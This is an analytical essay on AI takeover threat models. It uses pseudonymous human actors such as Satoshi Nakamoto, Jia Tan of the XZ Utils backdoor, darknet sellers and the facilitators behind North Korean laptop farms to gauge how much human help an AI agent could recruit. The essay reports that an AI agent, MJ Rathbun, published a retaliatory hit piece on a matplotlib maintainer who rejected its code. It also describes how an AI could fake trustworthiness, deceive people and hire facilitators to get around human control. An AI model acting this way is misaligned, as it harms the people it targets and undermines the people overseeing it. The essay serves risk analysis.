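# Pseudonymous human actors as a guide to how much human help an AI could win

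## What the human cases are supposed to show

A pseudonymous actor is a person or group known to others only by an assumed name and by actions taken under it. The programmer who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto released Bitcoin, the first successful digital currency, in 2009, and recruited volunteers who never learned whom they were helping. Others have run markets, led criminal businesses and started political movements. People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence cite these careers as evidence that an AI with an internet connection might also get strangers to write code, move money and take risks, since the human actors did so without revealing a face, address or legal name.

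The reasoning concerns AI agents, which are AI models that take actions over many steps, such as sending messages, using websites or spending money. An agent has no body, so to get something done in a warehouse, a bank branch or a laboratory, it needs a machine it can control or a person who helps. Cooperation here means the help that other people give, knowingly or not, as work, money, skill, silence or accepted risk.

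### The objection that an AI has no body

People who doubt that AI could do great harm often argue that computers have no arms or legs and that people can always switch them off. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an essay that opposes this view, attributes versions of it to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the science writer Michael Shermer and the economics blogger Noah Smith.

In early 2023, Smith argued that a language model could only talk to people, so it could destroy humanity only by talking them into destroying themselves, which he thought unlikely, or by teaching them how. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026), he wrote that he had overlooked language models' ability to write code, which they can do from start to finish without a person at each step. He continued to argue that robotics is still rudimentary and that AI will need humans as its agents in the physical world for years.

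A great deal of ordinary business lies between the two routes that Smith considered in 2023. A stranger can also be persuaded to rent a server, sign a lease or carry a parcel without learning what it is for. Smith quotes a 2022 scenario of this kind by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky's AI emails DNA sequences to a firm that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone who has no idea that the client is an AI to mix the proteins. Whether or not the chemistry would work, the plan needs very little human help, only a firm to fill an order and one person to do an odd job.

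*Memetic Judo #2*, a collection of such answers, includes a shorter reply that it credits to Karl von Wendt. The reply is that if an AI could not change the world without a body, neither could a human dictator, who cannot invade a country on his own. This answers the simple objection that an AI has no body, because it shows that large-scale power does not come from muscles. But a dictator holds an office and commands officers who know his face, so the comparison does not show how someone who has neither would get started.

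Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave a version without the office in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He deliberately assumed no superhuman genius, only an AI that can do whatever a human can do when working remotely from a computer. Its advantage comes from the number of copies that could run. Using a colleague's estimates of the cost of training and running such a system, he calculated that whoever built the first one could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, before the copies earn any money to rent more computers.

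Karnofsky argues that AIs could be dangerous without bodies because they could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money through research and trading. He compares them to a hypothetical population of highly skilled humans on another planet, as large as Earth's and growing fast, who set out to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He argues that people on Earth should worry about those humans, and so should also worry about a large population of AIs without bodies.

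The comparison keeps the human mind but removes the human body. Anyone who thinks an AI is harmless because it has no body would have to say the same of the other planet, and few would. But some of the alarm comes from the size of the planet's population, and a reader might feel calm about one clever person there, or fifty. The thought experiment also includes no facts about how people on Earth would respond, such as whether firms would hire these distant experts or whether anyone would keep working for them after learning what they were planning.

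Karnofsky considers the objection that humans could unplug the servers, and grants that this would make things harder for the AIs. In his sketch, the AIs get around this partly by recruiting people, through deception, threats or promises of good treatment later, to rent property and servers on their behalf. Whether people would do this is a question about human behaviour, which a thought experiment cannot settle.

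Pseudonymous actors are the nearest thing to a real test of how much human help an AI could win. Karnofsky's argument does not rest on them, so this step is a reconstruction. The programmers who helped Satoshi Nakamoto received text and code, which an expert on another planet could have sent just as well. They could not see a face, check a passport or find anyone to sue. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes powerful AI in much the same terms, as a system that has no body but has all the interfaces of a human who works virtually, including the means to give directions to humans.

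The test is flawed in both directions because humans and AIs have different advantages. Every pseudonymous actor was a human with a body, a place to sleep and a lifetime of practice in dealing with other people. The founder of Silk Road, an online drug market that opened in 2011 with no sellers, grew the first batch of hallucinogenic mushrooms himself. But no human actor had the numbers or speed that Amodei expects of AI. He predicts millions of instances of one model, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world may respond too slowly for them to make full use of that speed.

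Each factor that helped the human actors needs a separate check. A factor transfers if it would help an AI as it helped them. The human record as a whole understates how much help an AI could win if a comparable AI would win more than the humans did, and overstates it if the AI would win less.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case against reading much into an AI's skills. They distinguish capability, roughly what a system can do, from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but knowledge and tools have given them the power to alter the planet's climate.

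Having separated capability from power, Narayanan and Kapoor break the usual fear into two steps. First, growing capability gives AI systems power, and then that power leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capability will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they dispute that power has to follow, because people and organisations decide what a system can access. They point to familiar controls: audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a threshold, and the security rule of "least privilege", under which a program gets only the access its task requires.

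On the opposing view, capability leads almost automatically to power. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* includes this view in the argument it goes on to question. According to that argument, superhuman AI systems would gradually come to control the future because they would have easier access to power and resources than the average human.

Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, raises an objection from politics. He observes that physicists are not running the world. He argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate, and that Donald Trump has it because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete others in ordinary commercial ways, and does not expect a single AI to outthink everyone. A commenter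 on the essay replied that thousands of near-identical copies of a model could pursue their goals together, with a physicist's understanding and a politician's feel for people. The commenter may be right about how well the copies would work with one another, but the copies would still have to win the trust of the first human, which is the harder part of Patel's point.

Satoshi Nakamoto began with no office, no known employer and no reputation, yet strangers gave the name authority over a project that grew into an industry. This is evidence that a newcomer can, at least sometimes, earn the kind of legitimacy Patel describes. It is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. The human actors chose their own tools and went online without asking anyone's permission, whereas a company that deploys an AI agent chooses the agent's accounts, budget and permissions. Satoshi's success bears on how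 much help a capable actor can win once it is free to act on the internet, but most of Narayanan and Kapoor's case concerns how often AI agents will have that freedom.

Long before anyone asked about machines, political theorists argued that power depends on other people's help. Étienne de La Boétie, a sixteenth-century French magistrate, wrote in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* that one man can dominate millions because they lend him the eyes that spy on them and the hands that beat them, and that he falls if they stop. David Hume argued in "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741) that a sultan might drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his own soldiers by their opinion. In *On Violence* (1970), Hannah Arendt defined power as the human ability to act in concert, which belongs to a group and lasts only while the group holds together. Gene Sharp applied the idea to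 resistance in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), listing what a ruler depends on, such as labour, skills and material resources, and arguing that people can withhold all of it. If these writers are right, a ruler's own body contributes almost nothing to his power, and an actor without a body lacks only what a ruler also has to get from other people. Arendt saw a limit to this dependence, writing that robot soldiers might one day let a single man destroy whomever he pleased at the push of a button. An AI that controlled its own factories and weapons would no longer need anyone's cooperation, so the human cases are informative about the years before that, while machines still depend on people.

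### The actors behind the names

Satoshi Nakamoto published the design of Bitcoin in 2008 and the software early the next year, worked on it with volunteers by email and on a web forum, and had withdrawn by 2011. Fortune (2024) put Satoshi's holdings at over a million bitcoins, which had not moved in well over a decade, so Satoshi did not use them to pay for help. Tom's Hardware described Satoshi's identity as unknown fifteen years after the last public message, though journalists keep proposing candidates.

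The operator of Silk Road, who used the name Dread Pirate Roberts, took a commission on drug sales and paid a small staff he had never met. In October 2013 the FBI arrested Ross Ulbricht, a Texan, and a jury later convicted him of running the site.

Someone using the name "Jia Tan" contributed to XZ Utils, a small free data-compression program that most Linux systems include. Jia Tan did useful work for more than two years and became a maintainer of the project, then put a backdoor (a hidden way in) into the releases of early 2024. An engineer investigating an unexplained half-second delay found it within weeks.

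Ransomware groups such as LockBit write software that locks a victim's files, and they let other criminals use it. These "affiliates" break into victims' systems and share the ransom with the group, whose leaders they know only by screen names.

North Korean remote workers take IT jobs at foreign companies under false or stolen identities and send much of their pay to their government. The worker is the pseudonymous actor, and the help is the wages and trust the employer gives.

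"Q" began posting on an anonymous message board in October 2017, claimed to be an official with a high security clearance, and hinted that Donald Trump was about to break up a secret ring of child abusers. The followers who decoded the posts became the movement called QAnon.

These actors differ more than their shared label suggests, and not all of them worked alone. The North Korean workers have a government behind them, and many security researchers suspect the same of Jia Tan, since few private individuals would spend two years on unpaid maintenance to plant one backdoor. A state can pay salaries, forge papers and wait. State-backed cases are therefore weaker evidence of what someone can do with only an internet connection, because the state's resources contributed to their success.

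### Existence proofs and base rates

An existence proof is a single case that shows something can happen, but not how often. Satoshi's case is enough to refute the objection that an actor without a visible body can do nothing. Predicting how the next such actor will fare requires a base rate, which is the share of all attempts that succeed.

Nobody knows how often pseudonymous actors in general succeed. People know Satoshi's name because Bitcoin worked, while someone who announced a digital currency to a mailing list and got no reply left almost no record. An estimate based on the famous cases would therefore be too high. Where failures can be counted, as with the drug markets that followed Silk Road, most careers are short.

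Fame also distorts the sample by leaving out covert actors who were never caught. Jia Tan is famous because someone found the backdoor. If another contributor has done the same thing to another program without being noticed, that success is missing from the record, along with all the obscure failures. The known cases therefore make success look too common for public projects like Bitcoin, but for infiltration they could make it look either too common or too rare.

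A low base rate is also less of an obstacle to an actor who can try many times. Suppose that one attempt in ten thousand wins serious help from strangers. Someone who can make only five attempts in a lifetime has about a 0.05 percent chance of succeeding. If attempts are independent, an actor who makes ten thousand has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63 percent, of succeeding at least once. The millions of instances that Amodei describes could make that many attempts in an afternoon.

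That calculation is weakest in its assumption that the attempts are independent. Ten thousand approaches from copies of one model would share a style and the same blind spots, and the people they target talk to one another and install filters. If the first thousand approaches fail for a common reason, the rest will probably fail for it too. The arithmetic still shows that an existence proof is worth more to an actor that can make many attempts with little effort than to one that can make only a few, though how much more depends on how quickly the targets learn.

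### Four measures of help

The useful questions about human cooperation with an AI are how many people help, how much they give up, what risks they take, and how long they keep helping. Whether an AI could win human cooperation at all is too coarse a question to answer from these or any other cases. In a trivial sense the answer is already yes, since AI agents had begun hiring people for small errands by 2026.

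Laboratory tests of AI persuasion show why cost and risk each need separate consideration. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss one such study, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. In some of its tests, people only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking with an AI, so they gave up nothing by agreeing. In others, the AI tried to persuade them to give a £20 bonus to charity, but people give to charity every day without any AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such results do not necessarily show whether an AI could persuade anyone to do something dangerous. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. A model could do very well on these low-stakes tests without disproving that prediction.

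Q had the largest audience of any actor here, numbering in the millions. Most of those people gave only attention and belief. Some gave up far more, including ties to their families, and a few committed crimes, but the size of the audience doesn't show how few these people were. Jia Tan's plan, by contrast, depended on the trust of essentially one person, the overworked volunteer who had maintained XZ Utils for years and was glad of the help. Cooperating seemed to benefit him on balance, because it reduced his workload.

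Helpers who give similar amounts of time can take very different risks. A volunteer who tested Bitcoin in 2009 gave up some evenings and some electricity. A Silk Road moderator may have put in similar hours, for a wage, and faced years in prison. People will do a good deal for a stranger when the worst outcome is wasted time, so the moderator is much stronger evidence of what someone known only by a pseudonym can get people to do. The helper's knowledge also matters, because someone who doesn't know the purpose of a job can't weigh its dangers. The maintainer of XZ Utils, for example, put his reputation at risk without ever agreeing to. Such help can be just as useful to the actor, but it is evidence of successful concealment and little evidence of the helper's courage or loyalty.

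Duration matters because the more ambitious projects need people to come back. A clumsy lie can be enough to get someone to run a single errand, but it would not hold up through a month of daily messages. Jia Tan had to stay useful and in character for more than two years before inserting the backdoor, and the leaders of a ransomware brand have to keep affiliates who could quickly move to a competitor. Bitcoin is the extreme case, because its volunteers carried on after Satoshi stopped answering and have now kept the project running for far longer than Satoshi was involved.

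## How strangers come to trust a name without a face

The programmers who first tried Bitcoin could read the design and run the program, so they didn't have to take Satoshi Nakamoto's word for much. People using pseudonyms can earn trust through work that others can check or through a record of past dealings, such as a seller's ratings. Some arrangements reduce the need for trust, such as escrow, in which a third party holds a payment until both sides have done their part. An AI might do well with one of these and badly with another, since they require different things from whoever is behind the name.

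### Satoshi's paper and code

Satoshi announced Bitcoin on 31 October 2008 by sending a link to a short paper to a mailing list for cryptographers. The first replies were sceptical. Members asked how much bandwidth the system would need and whether it would be secure, and Satoshi answered them civilly over the following months. When the software came out, Hal Finney, an experienced cryptographic programmer on the list, ran it almost at once, reported bugs and received the first payment.

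People didn't need to know who Satoshi was, because anyone who doubted a claim about the system could test it against the paper or the code. The early developers largely deferred to Satoshi about what went into the software because Satoshi had written the program and knew it best. Deferring also carried little risk, since the code was public and anyone who disliked a change could refuse to run it. Most software requires more trust, because users install each update without reading it and so depend on the good intentions of whoever prepared it.

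### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

XZ Utils is software of that kind. Lasse Collin had run the project unpaid for well over a decade when the account named Jia Tan appeared. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), which reconstructs the affair from public emails and code records, dates Jia Tan's first patch (a proposed change to the code) to 29 October 2021. It added a small configuration file. The next one fixed a problem with building the program, and the patches that followed seem fine even in retrospect. Collin first accepted one in February 2022. But *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) recounts that in 2021 the same account replaced a function in another project, libarchive, with a less secure one, and nobody noticed.

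In April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar complained on the XZ mailing list that Jia Tan's latest patch was making no progress. Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's patches. On 19 May a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for his slowness and said that Jia Tan had been helping him privately and might take on a bigger role.

The emails became harsher in June. Kumar wrote that nothing would progress until there was a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded the list that this was an unpaid hobby project. Ens said he was sorry to hear it, then asked why Collin didn't hand the project over. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

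Kumar and Ens were probably inventions. The security journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the addresses in the campaign appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. The timeline concludes that the pressure worked, but the dates suggest that it was not the only cause. When Collin first mentioned a bigger role on 19 May, he had received months of useful patches and only one complaint and one fairly polite question. The later emails may have hurried a decision he was already considering. They would have achieved much less without a competent volunteer available.

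Jia Tan then gained authority in small steps. By September 2022 Jia Tan was announcing the contents of the next release. In November Collin redirected bug reports to an address that reached them both, and by 30 December, fourteen months after the first patch, Jia Tan could add code directly. In March 2023 Jia Tan published a release and arranged for Google's automated testing service to send its bug reports to Jia Tan's account. In January 2024 Jia Tan moved the project's website to a service that Jia Tan controlled.

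The backdoor went in on 23 February 2024, inside test files that reviewers could not practically read. Jia Tan then wrote to a developer of Fedora, a version of Linux, urging him to adopt the new release. A "Hans Jansen", who had sent patches in 2023 and otherwise left no trace online, made the same request to Debian, another version of Linux. On 28 March Andres Freund, the engineer who had been investigating the half-second delay, warned Debian privately, and he told the public the next day. By then the code had reached test versions of both systems. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* reports Freund's comment that the discovery was accidental and required a lot of coincidences.

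Collin had checked Jia Tan's work and rightly found it good. His checks were evidence of skill and reliability, but they could not reveal Jia Tan's purpose, because someone planning a backdoor has every reason to send honest patches until the day it goes in. The trust Jia Tan spent more than a year earning also weakened the checking. An outsider's change needs a maintainer's approval, but a co-maintainer, as The Intercept (2024) explains, can add code without it.

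### Ratings on the drug markets

A buyer on a darknet market cannot inspect the goods beforehand or sue if they never arrive. Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten (2017), in *Order without Law*, asked whether ratings could make up for this. They used transactions from the original Silk Road and included only common drugs in standard sizes, so that they could compare sellers' prices fairly. Sellers with better ratings charged more and sold their stock faster than sellers with bad ratings or none.

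Purer drugs could earn a seller both the higher prices and the better ratings, even if no buyer ever looked at a rating. The closure of a market in March 2015 allowed a better test. The administrators of Evolution, one of two markets that together had more than 90 percent of the trade, shut the site and disappeared with about $34 million of their users' bitcoins. Many sellers moved to the other market, Agora, where they had to open new accounts with no ratings. Eschenbaum and Liebert (2022), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, tracked these sellers by their public encryption keys. Sellers publish these keys so that buyers can send them private messages, and the same key on two sites almost certainly belongs to the same seller.

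These sellers were the same people in the same trade, but without their ratings. Their prices fell by up to 9 percent on average, with the lowest point after seven to nine weeks, and recovered after about three months, the time a new seller typically needed to build a high rating. Eschenbaum and Liebert put the average loss at $4,800 per seller. They also calculated that a seller whom buyers recognise as good earns $1,650 a week more than the same seller would with a newcomer's rating.

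A stranger with decent merchandise and no reputation could apparently reach full standing on one of the largest criminal markets of its day in only three months. Nautilus describes new vendors who got started by offering free samples and promising to match competitors' prices.

Sellers can carry some of their reputation from one market to another. *Reputation transferability across contexts* (Norbutas, Corten and Ruiter, 2020) linked more than 7,500 seller accounts and 2.5 million feedback messages across three markets over three years. The sellers who kept their old identity when a market closed were mostly successful ones. They used cryptography to prove who they were, and their history gave them an advantage over new entrants.

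Good ratings do not always raise prices. Jiao, Przepiorka and Buskens (2021) combined 107 studies of online markets and confirmed that reputation has an effect, but its size varied widely. Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie (2025) point out in *The Risk Creates the Reward* that about 41 percent of those studies found that a good reputation had no effect on prices or lowered them. Their own data covered 10,465 exchanges on a later market, Silk Road 3.1. There, a good rating raised the price more for drugs that are harder for buyers to check, such as heroin, than for prescription pills, which a buyer can recognise in a photograph by their markings and packaging.

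### Escrow

*Trust intermediary in a cryptomarket for illegal drugs* (Andrei, Barrera and colleagues, 2023) tests the expectation that escrow would flourish among anonymous criminals, using 466,714 transactions by 2,566 sellers on AlphaBay between 2015 and 2017. Sellers could offer escrow or demand payment in advance, and about four in five listings used escrow. The paper compares listings by the same seller at roughly the same time, controlling for the drug, quantity and price.

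Listings with escrow sold about five fewer items than comparable listings without it, and the average listing sold about fifteen. The gap was wider for sellers with many good reviews, so buyers who already trusted a seller seem to have found escrow unnecessary. Escrow increased sales only on purchases above roughly $1,100, where a seller might gain more from one theft than he would lose from a ruined reputation. Andrei and colleagues also suspect that escrow crowds out goodwill, because buyers left warmer reviews after paying in advance, though they call this evidence suggestive. One weakness of the comparison is that a seller may demand advance payment for the products he expects to sell well, and comparing listings from the same seller doesn't remove this bias.

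Escrow also requires someone to hold the money. On Evolution the administrators held it, and it vanished with everything else. Escrow had moved buyers' trust from pseudonymous sellers to pseudonymous administrators, who had far more to steal.

### When good work is cheap

Escrow would work for an AI much as it does for a pseudonymous human. A buyer who pays only when the goods arrive doesn't need to know whether a human sent them, and the same is mostly true of a buyer who relies on a seller's ratings. But both systems require that the buyer can confirm delivery and that a deposit or a lost reputation can cover the stakes. No deposit would have covered the damage Jia Tan could do with the access Collin granted. People filling a position like that have to judge the candidate, and online they do so mostly from the candidate's work.

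AI agents can produce such work quickly, but a good patch has two uses for a maintainer. It improves the program, and it is evidence about the sender. Suppose that one newcomer in ten will stay and help for years. Nine in ten of those who will stay send twenty good patches in their first months, while only one in twenty of the rest would go to the trouble. By Bayes' rule, the chance that someone who has sent twenty good patches will stay is

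(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.67.

Now suppose an agent can write twenty good patches in an afternoon, so nine in ten newcomers of either kind send them. The same calculation gives 0.1, the maintainer's estimate before opening the first patch. The maintainer has therefore learned nothing about who sent the patches, even though the code is as good as before.

An AI can write patches with little effort, which helps it win trust for as long as maintainers treat patches as a sign of commitment. Jia Tan had to work for more than two years to win trust in one project. An agent could court several hundred projects at once, but each maintainer would still set the pace, and one who takes months to answer email, as Collin did, would keep the agent waiting just as long. Once maintainers notice how little effort the patches take, they will want other evidence, which honest and dishonest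 agents will find equally hard to supply.

### How often maintainers accept code from agents

On GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code, a contributor proposes a change by opening a pull request, which a maintainer can merge or close. When people write the code, maintainers merge about four requests in five. They merged 82.6 percent of 6,149 such requests in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) and 78.9 percent of 199,343 in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026).

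Acceptance rates for AI agents vary much more. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports an average of 83 percent for OpenAI's Codex and 45 percent for GitHub's Copilot. Documentation and other maintenance work was accepted more often than new features and bug fixes. Codex's rate looks similar to that of humans, but people who run an agent on their own project will naturally accept much of what it writes, and their acceptance isn't evidence that a stranger would trust it.

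Comparisons within the same projects are more informative and less favorable to AI agents. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers five busy projects in the first half of 2025, where nearly all the agent requests came from one product, Devin. Maintainers merged 41 percent of the agents' requests and 80 percent of the humans', with a gap of 16 to 58 percentage points in every project. The agents' requests were less likely to be approved, but once a request was approved, it made no difference who had written it.

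Worse code must explain some of that, and neglect explains some too. In one of the five projects, crewAI, the only comment from anyone else on 162 of the 283 agent requests was an automatic review by other AI agents, posted from a maintainer's account. One such request then waited eight days without approval until Devin closed it for inactivity. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a hand-checked sample of rejected agent requests in which the main causes included reviewers abandoning the request, duplicates and failed tests. Human newcomers face this problem too. An older study of 350 failed requests, which *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* summarises, attributed the failures more to poor coordination and communication than to defects in the code.

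A person's name on a pull request does not remove the disadvantage of AI-written code. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, examined 567 pull requests that developers had produced with Anthropic's Claude Code in 157 projects. Maintainers merged these less often than the same developers' own requests to the same projects, and 45.1 percent of the merged Claude Code requests needed further changes. Because the developers' standing was the same in both cases, the difference probably comes mostly from the code or from how reviewers regard AI-written code.

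Agents write much better code now than they did in early 2025, so the part of the gap due to quality has probably shrunk. The part due to neglect could grow, because faster agents send more requests to the same number of tired volunteers. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that few projects had written guidance on AI agents, though some of those that did insisted on human responsibility, and one warned contributors that "an AI summary isn't enough by itself". Merging a patch is also a much smaller favour than making its author a maintainer.

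### The matplotlib dispute

Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the Python programming language, has about 130 million downloads a month. The project required a human behind any new code, someone who could show that they understood it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, explains that it adopted this rule because of a flood of poor AI-written contributions. In February 2026 he closed a pull request from an account named MJ Rathbun, which belonged to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents on a personal computer. The account was ten days old, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026).

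The agent responded by publishing a blog post about Shambaugh. It had looked up his past contributions and found that he too had submitted speed improvements. It accused him of hypocrisy, insecurity and prejudice against AI, and mainly demanded that maintainers judge code on its merits, whoever wrote it. The agent later apologised.

Shambaugh's reply was more about people than code. He had set the task aside for beginners, and had spent longer describing it than he would have needed to do it himself, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from it and perhaps stay. That effort, he wrote in a follow-up, "is wasted on ephemeral AI agents". The maintainers wanted a future contributor more than the patch, and had little reason to expect a ten-day-old agent to become one. They later decided that the patch's speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they would have rejected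 it anyway. One of Shambaugh's readers thought he could have avoided the quarrel by rejecting it on that ground.

Jia Tan stayed helpful and polite with a slow maintainer while the complaints came from accounts under other names. But MJ Rathbun attacked under the same name it was using to ask for trust, and got nothing from matplotlib. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw elsewhere took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to its post. He thinks the same attack would work today on the right person, and Collin's emails of June 2022 make that easy to believe.

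It is unclear how much of this an AI did unprompted. The agent's operator came forward anonymously and said they had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, had sent it mostly replies of five to ten words, and had neither ordered the attack nor read it beforehand. In a final post, reprinted by the AI Incident Database (2026), Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI.

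### Whether a changing agent can carry a reputation

Ratings are useful partly because they show what a seller is like and partly because they give the seller something to lose. Both reasons assume that whoever earned the rating will also do the next job, which is not certain even among humans. An encryption key proves only that somebody holds it, and the founder of Silk Road took the name Dread Pirate Roberts from a story in which successive pirates inherit it. Replacing the model behind an AI agent can be easier than arranging for a new person to take over a name, because it can require changing only one line in a settings file.

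MJ Rathbun's operator repeatedly switched the agent between models from several companies so that no single company would see everything it was doing. The agent started each session with no memory beyond a set of text files, including a description of its personality that it was allowed to rewrite. The operator could not say when the line "Don't stand down" had been added to that file or changed. Even if matplotlib had accepted fifty good patches from the account, its maintainers would have had little reason to expect the fifty-first to come from the same model under the same instructions.

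An agent that keeps one model and one set of files could be more consistent than any human. It could also start with the record of every other agent running on the same model, an advantage no human newcomer has. A maintainer who has had good experience with Codex has some reason to expect competent code from a new Codex account. But that record is mostly evidence of skill and is a poor guide to conduct, because two agents on the same model can have different instructions and operators, and a skilled contributor can still act in bad faith, as Jia Tan did.

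These are reasons for people to be careful about trusting an agent, but they won't necessarily stop it from winning trust. Collin knew Jia Tan only through messages and code. An agent that tried the same thing for 28 months would probably run on several successive models, but Collin would have noticed the changes only if the tone or quality slipped. The agent would only need to seem like the same contributor from month to month, and with good notes it could keep up a friendship from one model to the next.

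Having something to lose is harder to transfer from a pseudonymous human to an AI agent. A darknet seller who cheats loses perhaps $1,650 a week of his own income. When an agent's account loses its good reputation, the operator bears the loss, if anyone does. Shambaugh asked MJ Rathbun's operator to shut the agent down, and the account became inactive. The operator remained anonymous and could open another account under a new name at no cost.

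## Bodies, local helpers and hired hands

An account with a good reputation can win a stranger's trust, but a person still has to sign for a parcel, take a drug test or walk into a bank. Most pseudonymous actors could do such things themselves or knew someone nearby who would. An AI agent needs a facilitator, a local person who handles tasks that require a body or a legal identity on behalf of a remote actor. The human cases are a good guide to AI only if the actors' success did not depend much on having a body.

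### Friends, offices and Satoshi

Ross Ulbricht had help from a friend before any stranger worked for him. Richard Bates, a programmer he knew from university, testified at Ulbricht's trial in 2015 that he had helped with the code for Silk Road, and that Ulbricht told him what the site was only after Bates insisted on knowing. The site was earning little or nothing then, so Ulbricht could offer Bates only friendship. Once the site earned commissions, he could pay moderators he never met. An AI might therefore find the later part of such a career easier to copy than the beginning, unless its operator gives it a starting budget.

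To outsiders, the ransomware group Conti was a set of screen names. In early 2022, after the group declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, someone leaked tens of thousands of its internal messages. They showed that Conti ran much like an ordinary software company, with salaried programmers and testers, recruiters who searched normal job sites, and physical offices for some teams. Most staff still worked by message, and some recruits apparently did not know at first that they had joined a criminal business. A group like this probably doesn't need an office, but having one lets managers watch and vet some staff face to face, which an AI could not do.

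Satoshi Nakamoto is the counterexample. Nobody has found an office, a paid assistant or a friend who ran errands for Bitcoin, although nobody can rule these out while Satoshi remains unidentified. Volunteers supplied their own computers and electricity, and later developers took over the project through emails and forum posts. Satoshi could manage without facilitators because Bitcoin is software and its users already owned the machines it ran on. Satoshi must have paid for an internet connection somewhere, but an AI agent gets that from its operator. Lacking a body is therefore only a small disadvantage for an AI whose project consists entirely of text and code. Most of the other actors wanted something that text and code could not supply.

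### North Korean workers and their American hosts

North Korean programmers who take jobs at American companies usually work from China or Russia. Fortune (2025) cites UN estimates that the scheme brings their government up to $600 million a year. The programming is easy to do from abroad, but an employer also mails a laptop to an American address, expects it to connect from there, reports the wages under an American's name and may ask for a drug test.

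The usual solution is what investigators call a laptop farm, and Matthew Knoot of Nashville ran a small one. Companies sent him laptops addressed to "Andrew M.", a real American whose identity the group had stolen. Knoot installed software that let a North Korean in China operate the machines, so the companies believed that Andrew M. was working in Nashville. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*, at least four companies paid more than $250,000 for this work in about a year. Knoot received $15,100 of it, and in May 2026 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

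Americans now sell these workers a wider range of services. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) lists appearing on camera in job interviews, lending out social media accounts, shipping packages, and giving fingerprints and urine samples. The workers advertise on well-known job boards and look for people who are short of money. They often claim to be Chinese, or Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine, and invent companies and documents to support the story.

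Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian from Kyiv, ran a website that sold and rented identities to overseas workers, who used them to get hired at 40 American companies. He managed as many as 871 identities and paid people in Virginia, Tennessee and California to host computers, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*. His case may be the most relevant to AI, because he employed the American hosts remotely. A judge sentenced him to 60 months in February 2026.

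In one of the largest cases, investigators searched Christina Chapman's Arizona home in October 2023 and found more than 90 company laptops. She also posted 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border, and forged payroll cheques, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). Kejia Wang of New Jersey ran the best-paid group in these cases. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes how he supervised at least five other facilitators, who kept hundreds of computers in their homes and used the stolen identities of at least 80 people. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced guilty pleas by three men in Georgia who had lent out their own identities.

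| Helpers | American firms deceived | Revenue of the scheme | Paid to the helpers | Helpers' share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | 309 | $17.1 million | $176,850 | 1% | 102 months |
| Kejia Wang, Zhenxing Wang and four others | more than 100 | $5 million | nearly $700,000 | 14% | 108 and 92 months for the Wangs |
| Alexander Travis, Jason Salazar and Audricus Phagnasay | not given separately | $1.28 million | $59,347 | 5% | guilty pleas |
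| Erick Prince | more than 64 | $943,069 | $89,000 | 9% | 18 months |
| Matthew Knoot | at least 4 | $250,000 | $15,100 | 6% | 18 months |

The shares are approximate, since prosecutors give minimum figures for most of the sums and some schemes had other helpers. Even so, facilitators were paid little. Travis, then on active duty in the US Army, received most of the money in the Georgia case, while Phagnasay received $3,450 and faced a federal conviction. Travis and Salazar went to drug tests in place of the overseas workers.

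Some helpers knew more than others. Prosecutors say the Georgia men knew that the workers were outside the United States, which is enough to recognise a fraud but not North Korea's involvement in it. Chapman told the FBI that she had no idea North Korea was involved. If that is true, she accepted the risk of prison without knowing who her client was. An AI could give a false account of itself just as easily as these workers did.

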